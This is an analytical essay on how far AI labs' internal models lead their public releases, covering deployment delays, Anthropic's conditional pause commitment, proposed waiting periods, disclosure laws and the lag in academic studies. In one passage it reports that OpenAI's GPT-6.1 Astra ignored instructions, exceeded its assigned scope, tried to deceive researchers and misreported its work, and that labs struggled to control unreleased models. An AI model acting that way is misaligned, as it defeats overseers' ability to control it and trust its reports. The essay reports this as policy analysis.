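| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | 29 September 2026 at the latest | Press reports of its cancellation | None | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Unknown | | None known | 17 November 2026 |
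| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September 2026 at the latest | Announcement | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 |

These waits aren't precisely comparable, because their starting dates mark different events. Q* may have been only an early experiment. Anthropic was still training Mythos Preview when staff began using it, so the wait from the end of training was shorter than 42 days. The July date for Astra comes from *GPT 6*, an online data sheet that also lists a pause in reinforcement learning from 14 to 28 August. If OpenAI continued training Astra itself after 28 August, it finished the model less than a week before launch. The waits for o1, Mythos Preview and Astra therefore probably overstate the deployment lag. The waits for Argon and GPT-6.1 Astra understate it, since the labs must have had both models before the public heard of them.

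OpenAI may have released GPT-5.5 about a month after finishing its pre-training. Argus Report dates the end of pre-training for a model codenamed Spud to 24 March 2026, and *the openai trajectory* identifies Spud as GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April. But Argus Report also gives 16 April as the launch date, a week too early, so its March date needs better support.

Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it, the first time it had required such a review before internal use (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Staff then used the model heavily for coding and generating data (Anthropic, *Alignment Risk Update*, 2026). In October, the Spanish technology site Xataka (2026) still listed Mythos Preview among the models that only a few organisations could use.

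Fable 5 doesn't fill the gap in that row because it is a separate model from Mythos Preview. Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public 105 days after staff began using Mythos Preview, but that interval isn't the lag of either model, and outsiders don't know when Anthropic first had Fable 5. General access can also be interrupted, as it was in June, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls.

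When measuring what the public could do, it doesn't matter which lab made the model. GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. If the early Mythos was already that good, the public was 58 days behind Anthropic's staff in this one skill.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. These were customers in its Daybreak programme, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI blocked internal use of Astra until it had evaluated the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend. Because a check like this delays access for staff as well as customers, it can shorten the time between first internal use and release without getting the model to the public any sooner.

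OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

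GPT-6.2 Astra reached paying ChatGPT users and developers on 17 November, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*. That was 49 days after the reports of the cancellation. It's unclear whether GPT-6.2 is GPT-6.1 with more training or a new model, so the 49 days don't measure the lag for either.

Google moved Gemini 4 Argon from limited to general access in about two weeks. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google announced the model for vetted cybersecurity teams in its Fairwind programme and gave no date for anyone else. Google then opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* dates the Fairwind rollout to October, so the partners may have waited a few days after the announcement.

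Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that free users still couldn't use Argon. It also reports Google's claim that, inside the company, Argon had raised code submissions by AI agents by more than 35% and cut rollbacks, where engineers undo a change, by nearly a third. Google probably needed at least a few weeks of internal use to measure these effects, but it hasn't said when that use began.

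### Evidence of stronger unreleased models

The case that labs have stronger models than they have released rests on mathematical results that the companies or their staff have announced, and on what employees have told a reporter anonymously.

| Claim | Who made it | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased Claude improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis (August 2026) | Anthropic | Two experts examined the paper |
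| OpenAI's technology solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids (September 2026) | OpenAI | Mathematicians think the proof looks correct but haven't fully vetted it |
| An unreleased model wrote 722 mathematical manuscripts (October 2026) | OpenAI | Computers can check many of the proofs, but others may contain errors |
| Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | An Anthropic employee | Several mathematicians ran the computer check, but there has been no peer review |
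| Both labs have models far stronger than their public ones (November 2026) | More than two dozen unnamed sources | None |

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) describes asking an unreleased research version of Claude to try to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis holds that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two of Anthropic's own mathematicians validated the paper, and Claude also produced a proof that a computer can check.

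Anthropic didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. On 20 November, 102 days later, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found one. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

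Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the check on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications by professional mathematicians, according to Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*, but HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* states that nobody had independently verified the result. The two articles seem to differ on what counts as verification. Lean can confirm that each step follows from the one before, but people must still check that the code states the real hypothesis and contains no hidden assumption. They also have to understand the argument, which may take years. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny.

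Even a correct proof wouldn't show how much better the internal model is, because some of the achievement may come from Alpöge's skill and the computing power Anthropic let him use. He is an expert who had worked with Claude for months, and the work produced more than 250,000 pages. Anthropic declined to comment, and the Associated Press didn't name the version of Claude. Only the Axios report discussed below identifies it as an unreleased research model.

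OpenAI's evidence makes it a little easier to separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more effort. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that the company had been giving open mathematical problems to its models for more than a year. The breakthroughs began when it upgraded to the model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Since OpenAI was already trying such problems, the upgrade probably caused much of the improvement. But OpenAI might since have built a public product on the same base model, in which case the public already has part of that improvement.

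*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that researchers were struggling to control the models in tests and that staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones.

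Neither company's reply settles whether the sources are right about the models' strength. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned that it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to improve security. So many people talked to Mills that it's hard to doubt the labs have better models in-house than they have released. But the claim that these models are "far more powerful" comes with no test scores or dates, so you can't convert it into a lead in months. Some of the sources also fear that executives will put profit before safety, and they may have picked the most alarming examples.

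A Hong Kong report on the same story, unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), stresses that the companies hadn't formally decided to stop releasing models. According to the report, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. A pause in training needn't widen the gap between internal and public models, because it delays both the internal model and its release.

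### Will labs hold models back for longer?

Buck and Anders of Redwood Research think competition keeps the gap between internal and public models small for now. They doubt that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. Buck guesses that a job at a frontier lab would currently be as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Most lab employees he asked gave similar answers.

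The 2.5-month guess covers safety methods, company politics and research ideas as well as models, so it isn't an estimate of how long labs hold models back. Buck thinks the safety work is the most valuable part. He already hears a lot of gossip from the labs, so someone without his contacts would gain more than 2.5 months.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues that releasing a model takes work that doesn't advance a lab's own research, such as building filters against dangerous requests, arranging secure hosting with cloud companies, and training the model to make things like slides and animations. If AI is speeding up the lab's research, each week spent on this work sets that research back more than it used to. A lab that expects to build superintelligence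 soon also has less to gain from selling its current model. Patel adds that releases which threaten jobs could provoke the public or the government, while internal research would attract less attention.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. The most common reasons were keeping an advantage over competitors (12 interviews) and limited computing power (10 interviews). One researcher thought that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries.

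In ten of the interviews, people also argued that labs have a reason to release models because they need revenue and investors. "Holding a model back is expensive," said a startup founder, who pointed out that labs have to keep raising billions. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could speed up or delay its releases. It raised about $81 billion, which reduces the need to sell every model immediately, but shareholders now expect growing sales.

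Safety rules can widen the gap even if a lab wants to release a model. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures, notes that California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a risk report before releasing a frontier model, but only to send the state periodic summaries for internal use. The post tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model didn't pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. Its author thinks delaying a release without also slowing development and internal use may do more harm than good.

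The completed waits in the table support Buck and Anders. o1 took about ten months to reach its first outside users and GPT-4 took about seven, whereas Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra took one to two months. Argon also counts against Patel, because it seems to have been useful to Google's own programmers, yet Google sold it to everyone else within two weeks of the announcement, at an introductory price.

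But those are only the waits that have ended. By October, Mythos Preview had gone more than seven months without general access, about as long as GPT-4's wait, and GPT-6.1 Astra may never be released. Both models are evidence for the claims of Patel and AI Futures, and Anthropic's research version of Claude might be too. It existed by 10 August, and if it produced the November proof, Anthropic had held it for at least 102 days by then. However, it may have been an early version of a model Anthropic has since released.

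The labs' stated reasons for holding models back don't fit Patel's explanation well. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. Neither company said it wanted to save the model for its own research, though either would have little reason to admit that. Xataka suspects that restricting access also protects the labs' lead, and cites OpenAI's claim to have stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

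Patel and the Redwood writers disagree less than it seems, because Buck and Anders also expect the gap to grow if AI speeds up one lab's research so much that it pulls clearly ahead. A lab in that position could release less without losing many customers. In November 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models had about the same score on Epoch's index, so neither lab could safely neglect its customers. The evidence therefore suggests fairly short release delays for most models in 2026, but we can infer little from it about what a lab with a secure lead would do.

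### What a constant delay can hide

A lab could release every model three months after finishing it and still leave the public further and further behind. If models improve by s points a year and the lab holds each one for L years, the gap in capability is:

$$\text{gap} = s \times L$$

If models improve by 14 ECI points a year, roughly the trend since 2024, a three-month lag leaves the public 3.5 points behind (14 × 0.25). At 28 points a year, the same lag leaves it 7 points behind, and the lab would have to release its models after six weeks to keep the gap at 3.5 points.

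Outsiders would also notice the faster progress late. Suppose a lab's internal progress doubles from 14 to 28 points a year on 1 January, and it keeps releasing each model after three months:

| Date | Internal model | Public model | Gap | Public gain over the last three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 160 | 156.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 April | 167 | 160 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 1 July | 174 | 167 | 7 | 7 |

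The public models improve at the old rate until April, because the lab trained them before the change. The gap has doubled by the time the public sees any acceleration. A steady trend in public scores is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed inside the labs in the last few months.

OpenAI's log-perplexity figures fell steeply in 2026, which suggests some acceleration inside the lab. Pachocki attributes most of this to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a small part to AI doing the research. He thinks AI could produce a rush of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. Progress in public models hadn't sped up in the same way by September 2026, when Epoch still put the trend at 14 ECI points a year. But OpenAI's figures can't be converted into ECI points, so they don't show how far ahead its internal models are.

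The formula also assumes smooth progress, and a single large jump can make the gap much bigger than an estimate based on the average rate. At 14 points a year, progress over the 42 days before partners got Mythos Preview would be only 1.6 points. Anthropic reported that the model's gains were above the previous trend, so its staff were probably more than 1.6 points ahead.

### When only one lab withholds its best model

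A comparison of public models can pick the wrong leader if one lab sells its best model and another doesn't. Write C for the score of each lab's internal model and L for how far, in years, its public model trails behind. If both labs improve by s points a year, lab A's apparent lead over lab B is:

$$\text{apparent lead} = (C_A - C_B) - s\,(L_A - L_B)$$

Suppose lab A's internal model scores 170 and lab B's scores 167. Lab A's public model is six months behind its internal one, while lab B's is one month behind.

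| | Progress of 14 points a year | Progress of 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A's public model | 163 | 156 |
| Lab B's public model | 165.8 | 164.7 |
| Apparent leader | Lab B, by 2.8 points | Lab B, by 8.7 points |
| Actual leader | Lab A, by 3 points | Lab A, by 3 points |

Lab B appears to be ahead in both cases. Faster progress makes the mistake bigger, even though neither lab has changed how long it waits.

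OpenAI may have been further ahead of Google in October 2026 than their public models suggested. When Google opened Argon, its best public model, to paying users that month, the model matched GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at 60% of the cost per task. But OpenAI also had GPT-6.1 Astra, which Gangwar describes as an expected major improvement, especially at working without human help.

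That doesn't prove OpenAI was ahead, because Google may also have had a better model than Argon, as it later did with Gemini 4 Carbon. It's also debatable whether GPT-6.1 Astra should count. A model that solves harder problems but exceeds its instructions counts as evidence of what OpenAI could build, but it may not count as evidence of what OpenAI could safely sell, or even use for its own research.

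A lab can also restrict what the public can do with a model it has released. According to Xataka, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. Hacking tests of Fable may therefore mostly measure how often it refuses. Approved users of Mythos can do more with the same model, so they would have a capability advantage over Fable users even if Anthropic released both versions the day training finished.

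## Which decisions depend on knowing who leads?

Anthropic has promised to delay its most capable future models in only two situations, and both depend on what its competitors have. To keep this promise, it needs to know how far ahead it is. A law that made every lab wait before using a new model would remove that need, but a regulator would have to know when each lab finished its models. People who rely on published tests of AI have a different problem, because the tested models are often more than a year old.

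### A promise to pause when ahead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other labs did. Version 3.0 (2026), in effect from 24 February, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if a careful lab stopped alone, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this update the policy's most significant yet.

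Anthropic's commitment to pause when ahead now has two conditions. The company must have a "highly capable" model, or be about to develop one, and have "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". If both are met, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

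| Anthropic has a highly capable model, and... | Commitment |
|---|---|
| clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay until there is a strong argument for safety |
| all close competitors clearly have strong safety measures | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| a close competitor has weak safety measures | None to delay |
| the evidence about competitors is unclear | None to delay |

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

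Anthropic kept the wording of the lead condition the same through version 3.4, in effect from 8 July, but changed what counts as highly capable. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July it was enough either that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or that AI progress was running at twice its normal rate, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. The second condition isn't met if AI only keeps an otherwise slowing field at its old pace.

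People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Someone who had pushed for the change wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The writer conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that this was Anthropic's fault. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was "of course massive". The commenter seems right about the effect, because Anthropic now has to know about everyone else's models and safeguards, whereas the old text only required it to examine its own.

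None of the usual measures of lead can show whether the condition is met. The threshold concerns AI research, so an overall benchmark score is too broad. Release dates are also inadequate, because a rival might keep a model that can replace a research staff to itself. Suppose a rival's public models reach each level nine months after Anthropic's internal ones. Anthropic is eight months ahead if the rival releases models one month after finishing them, but only three months ahead if the rival holds them for six months. The policy doesn't define "soon" or "significant". If "soon" means within six months, the condition could hold in the first case but not in the second.

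The condition also covers future leads, so Anthropic would need results from the same test of research ability on every lab's newest internal model, plus a forecast of how fast each lab is improving. Because the policy requires clear evidence, a rival's secrecy makes a pause less likely. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei himself thinks US frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and if he is right, the condition may never be met.

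Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information it needs and have to use its judgment. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks. An outside reviewer must also examine any report on a highly capable model if Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge it. But the board, the trust and the reviewer see only Anthropic's evidence and have no access to its rivals' models.

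An evaluator working inside several labs would be a better judge. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that in September 2026 Amodei proposed that each frontier lab give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. METR had already gained access to the best internal models of four companies that spring. Such an evaluator could run the same test in each lab and tell Anthropic only whether a rival was within six months of it, but it would know nothing about labs that refused to let it in.

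OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has a related clause that works in the opposite direction. If a rival develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. When the rival has released its model, OpenAI's condition is easier to check than Anthropic's because anyone can test the model.

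### Spending a lead

A lab with a six-month lead could spend three months on safety work and still finish first, but to plan on this it has to know how long its lead is. Publishing its results to see whether anyone can match them may shorten that lead, as publishing GPT-3 probably shortened OpenAI's.

If Anthropic announced a delay under its lead condition, it would be telling rivals that it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and that it thinks none of them is close. They might respond by working faster.

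Anthropic's actual delay in November 2026 sent no such signal. The company postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei wrote at the same time that AI couldn't yet build its own successor, so the delay was probably voluntary. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training begins. It accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

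It also matters whether a lab gives up its lead in products or in research. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos heavily during those months, so the delay reduced the company's lead in products but not necessarily in research. Zvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also concedes a lab can set an example on safety from second place. That weakens the case for protecting a lead whatever the consequences.

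Anthropic restricted Mythos to give defenders a head start, and the value of a head start depends on how close rivals are. Commey works out the chance that a chosen defender puts protection in place before attackers get an equally good model and before the public does. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which capable attackers find a substitute, and τ the time until public release. If both waiting times are exponential:

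$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda)\tau}\right)$$

Commey made up rates for illustration of 2.5 a year for defenders, or about five months each on average, and 0.95 a year for attackers. With a year's head start, the defender succeeds about 70% of the time. With 16 days, the time between the announcement of Mythos and the release of GPT-5.5, the chance is about 10%. These percentages aren't estimates for Mythos, but the comparison still matters to a lab deciding whether to withhold a model, because a rival can decide when the head start ends.

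### Making every lab wait

If every lab had to slow down equally, none of them would need to know whether it was ahead. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build a more capable one. A qualified agency could extend it. He says the wait would stop AI research from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for its own frontier models, with an exemption for safety work.

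In the simplest case, each model has to help build the next. A generation then takes the waiting period w plus the building time b, in days, and a lab gets through 365/(w + b) generations a year:

| Waiting period | Generations a year if building takes 180 days | If building takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| 14 days | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| 60 days | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 90 days | 1.4 | 3.0 |

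A 90-day wait cuts the slow lab's speed by about a third and the fast lab's by three quarters, so the rule would matter most once AI had greatly sped up research. Real labs would slow down less, because their staff and older models would keep working during the wait.

The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam called the regulator the plan's single point of failure. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that the essay covers controlling AI at length but not controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also expects rules aimed at labs with many lawyers to protect those labs from newcomers. The power to extend the wait is the part of the proposal most open to favouritism, since an agency could extend one company's wait but not its rivals'. A fixed wait for everyone would give officials less room to do this.

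Enforcement looks like the bigger problem to me. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from its 14-day rule. A national law with the same exemption would require someone to inspect what each model was doing.

Labs in other countries might not wait. Amodei says US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each wait shortened that lead by its full length, two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead, and six 60-day waits would use up a twelve-month one. To address this, he proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and doing more against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

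Patel supports the waiting period but wants the model to be public during it. Under his amendment, no lab could use a model to build its successor until the model had been public for at least 90 days. He thinks this would help labs find alignment problems, alert governments and keep the leading company from gaining too much power. Labs could still take time to build safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research.

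One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a model nobody trusts enough to release is even less fit to build its successor. This reply is strong if the danger comes from the model itself, but much weaker if it comes from the users. A lab can vet a few thousand employees but not millions of strangers, some of whom want help with a cyberattack. Anthropic gave that kind of reason for restricting Mythos.

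The dates for Mythos Preview show how differently the two rules would work. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic had finished the model by 7 April at the latest. Under Amodei's rule, Anthropic could have begun using it to build a successor at some point between 25 April and 6 July. Under Patel's rule, it would have had to wait until at least 7 September, 90 days after the launch of Fable 5, and that assumes Fable 5 counts as the public version of Mythos. Fable 5 is a separate model, so under a strict reading the 90-day wait wouldn't have begun.

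To enforce Amodei's rule, a regulator would need to know when each lab finished a model and when that model was first used to work on a successor, and both dates are private. Patel's rule replaces the first date with the date of general access, which is public, but the second is still private. Either rule would also need to define a new model, or a lab could keep training the same model indefinitely and never start the clock. Under Patel's rule, the regulator would also have to decide whether the clock stops while access is suspended, as it was for almost three weeks after Fable 5 launched.

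### What the law requires labs to disclose

Existing laws would give a regulator few of these dates. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper compared three laws and a US bill as they stood in January 2026:

| Law or bill | Status | What a lab must disclose about internal models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | General-purpose rules apply since August 2025 | Mainly a general safety framework, plus serious incidents. A detailed report is due when a model goes on the market |
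| California's SB 53 | In force | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, and incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Quarterly risk summaries, and incidents within 72 hours |
| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Nothing enforceable until the lab releases the model |

The New York date comes from Mondaq's "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (April 2026).

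Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules. First, it is often unclear whether a rule covers a given internal model. The EU, for example, exempts systems built solely for scientific research, while California and New York leave terms such as "extensively" undefined. Second, the rules are written as if models change in distinct steps, but a lab can retrain an internal model continuously. Third, regulators mostly learn what labs choose to tell them. The federal bill would let officials demand code and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site.

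Anthropic's policy goes further than these laws in one respect. The company promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Outsiders would then know that the model existed by the publication date, but not when staff first used it, because the 30 days run from Anthropic's decision.

### Published research describes old models

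Academic studies add to the labs' delays. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched a database of scholarly work for papers on large language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. It found 112,303 candidates, of which 18,574 tested a model. For 12,668 of those, it could compare the ECI scores of the tested model and the best public model at the time of the test. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, or about nine months of progress at 14 points a year. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

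The size of that gap depends heavily on estimated dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it for most of them. Among the 746 papers that state a date and test a model with an ECI score, the median gap is only 3.52 points, or about three months. Estimates that were six months too late could explain the whole difference, because the frontier gains about 7 points in that time. Researchers who record their dates may also tend to test newer models. The papers lag the frontier either way, but the nine-month estimate is much less certain than one would expect from the sample size.

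Researchers often test a cheap version of a model when a stronger one is available, so a low score doesn't always mean the model is old. The gap in points may also be growing simply because models are improving faster.

An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the model tested. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments with newer models, so they can't say how many of those conclusions are wrong.

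Medical research is further behind. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical papers, for January 2023 to June 2026. They could calculate the time from the release of the newest model family a study named to the study's publication for 5,775 of them. The average rose from about 4 months (1.33 quarters) to about 18 months (6.08 quarters).

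Some of that rise was inevitable, because a discontinued model gets three months older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that the lag would have reached 10.92 quarters, or almost 33 months, if researchers had kept studying the same mix of model families as in 2023. Researchers moved to newer models, but this offset only 56% of the drift.

The average may still be too low, since a study that used an early GPT-4 can be counted as using a later release in the same family. When the researchers assumed that every study used the earliest version, the lag grew about twice as fast.

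Randomised trials, the most rigorous kind of medical study, used the oldest models of any experimental design. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, against 3 months for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this to the choice of model rather than the time trials take, because trials of models still under development were no further behind than other studies, although there were only 22 such trials. That conclusion seems too strong. A two-year trial that began with GPT-3.5 when it was current would count as a study of a discontinued model because it was slow. Excluding such trials removes much of the delay that the comparison was supposed to detect.

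A hospital choosing a supplier based on the average study published in mid-2026 would be comparing models from around the end of 2024. Several labs have taken the lead since then. The version matters too, but half of the randomised trials that named a model didn't specify the version.

### Four dates for every model

Commey's approach to release records would help with some of these problems. It gives separate dates for the announcement, hosted access, the release of weights, and when a particular group can use the model. The last date varies by group because some, such as a small hospital, may lack the hardware to run a new open-weight model. Commey counts a group as gaining a capability when it can use the released weights or when it gets an adequate substitute, whichever comes first. If the hospital can already use an equally good model from someone else, the new weights don't add that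 capability.

| Error | Would the four dates remove it? |
|---|---|
| Comparing one lab's announcement with another's product launch | Yes |
| Assuming everyone can use a model once its weights are public | Yes, if someone records the date for each group |
| Mistaking a partners-only launch for a public one | Yes, if partners and the public count as separate groups |
| Treating the announcement as the day the lab finished the model | No |
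| Missing models that a lab never announces | No |
| Crediting the first version of a model with a later version's score | Only if each version has its own record |

With these records, readers could distinguish the publication of Google's PaLM paper in April 2022 from the model's release to developers in March 2023. But all four dates record when people outside the lab learned about a model or could use it, so two labs with identical records could have finished their models six months apart.

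Adding the dates when training ended and internal use began would fix most of that for the models in the record. If labs worry that these dates would help rivals, they could share the dates with a regulator or evaluator immediately and publish them a year later. DeepMind's Gopher paper similarly gave the model's training date a year after training.
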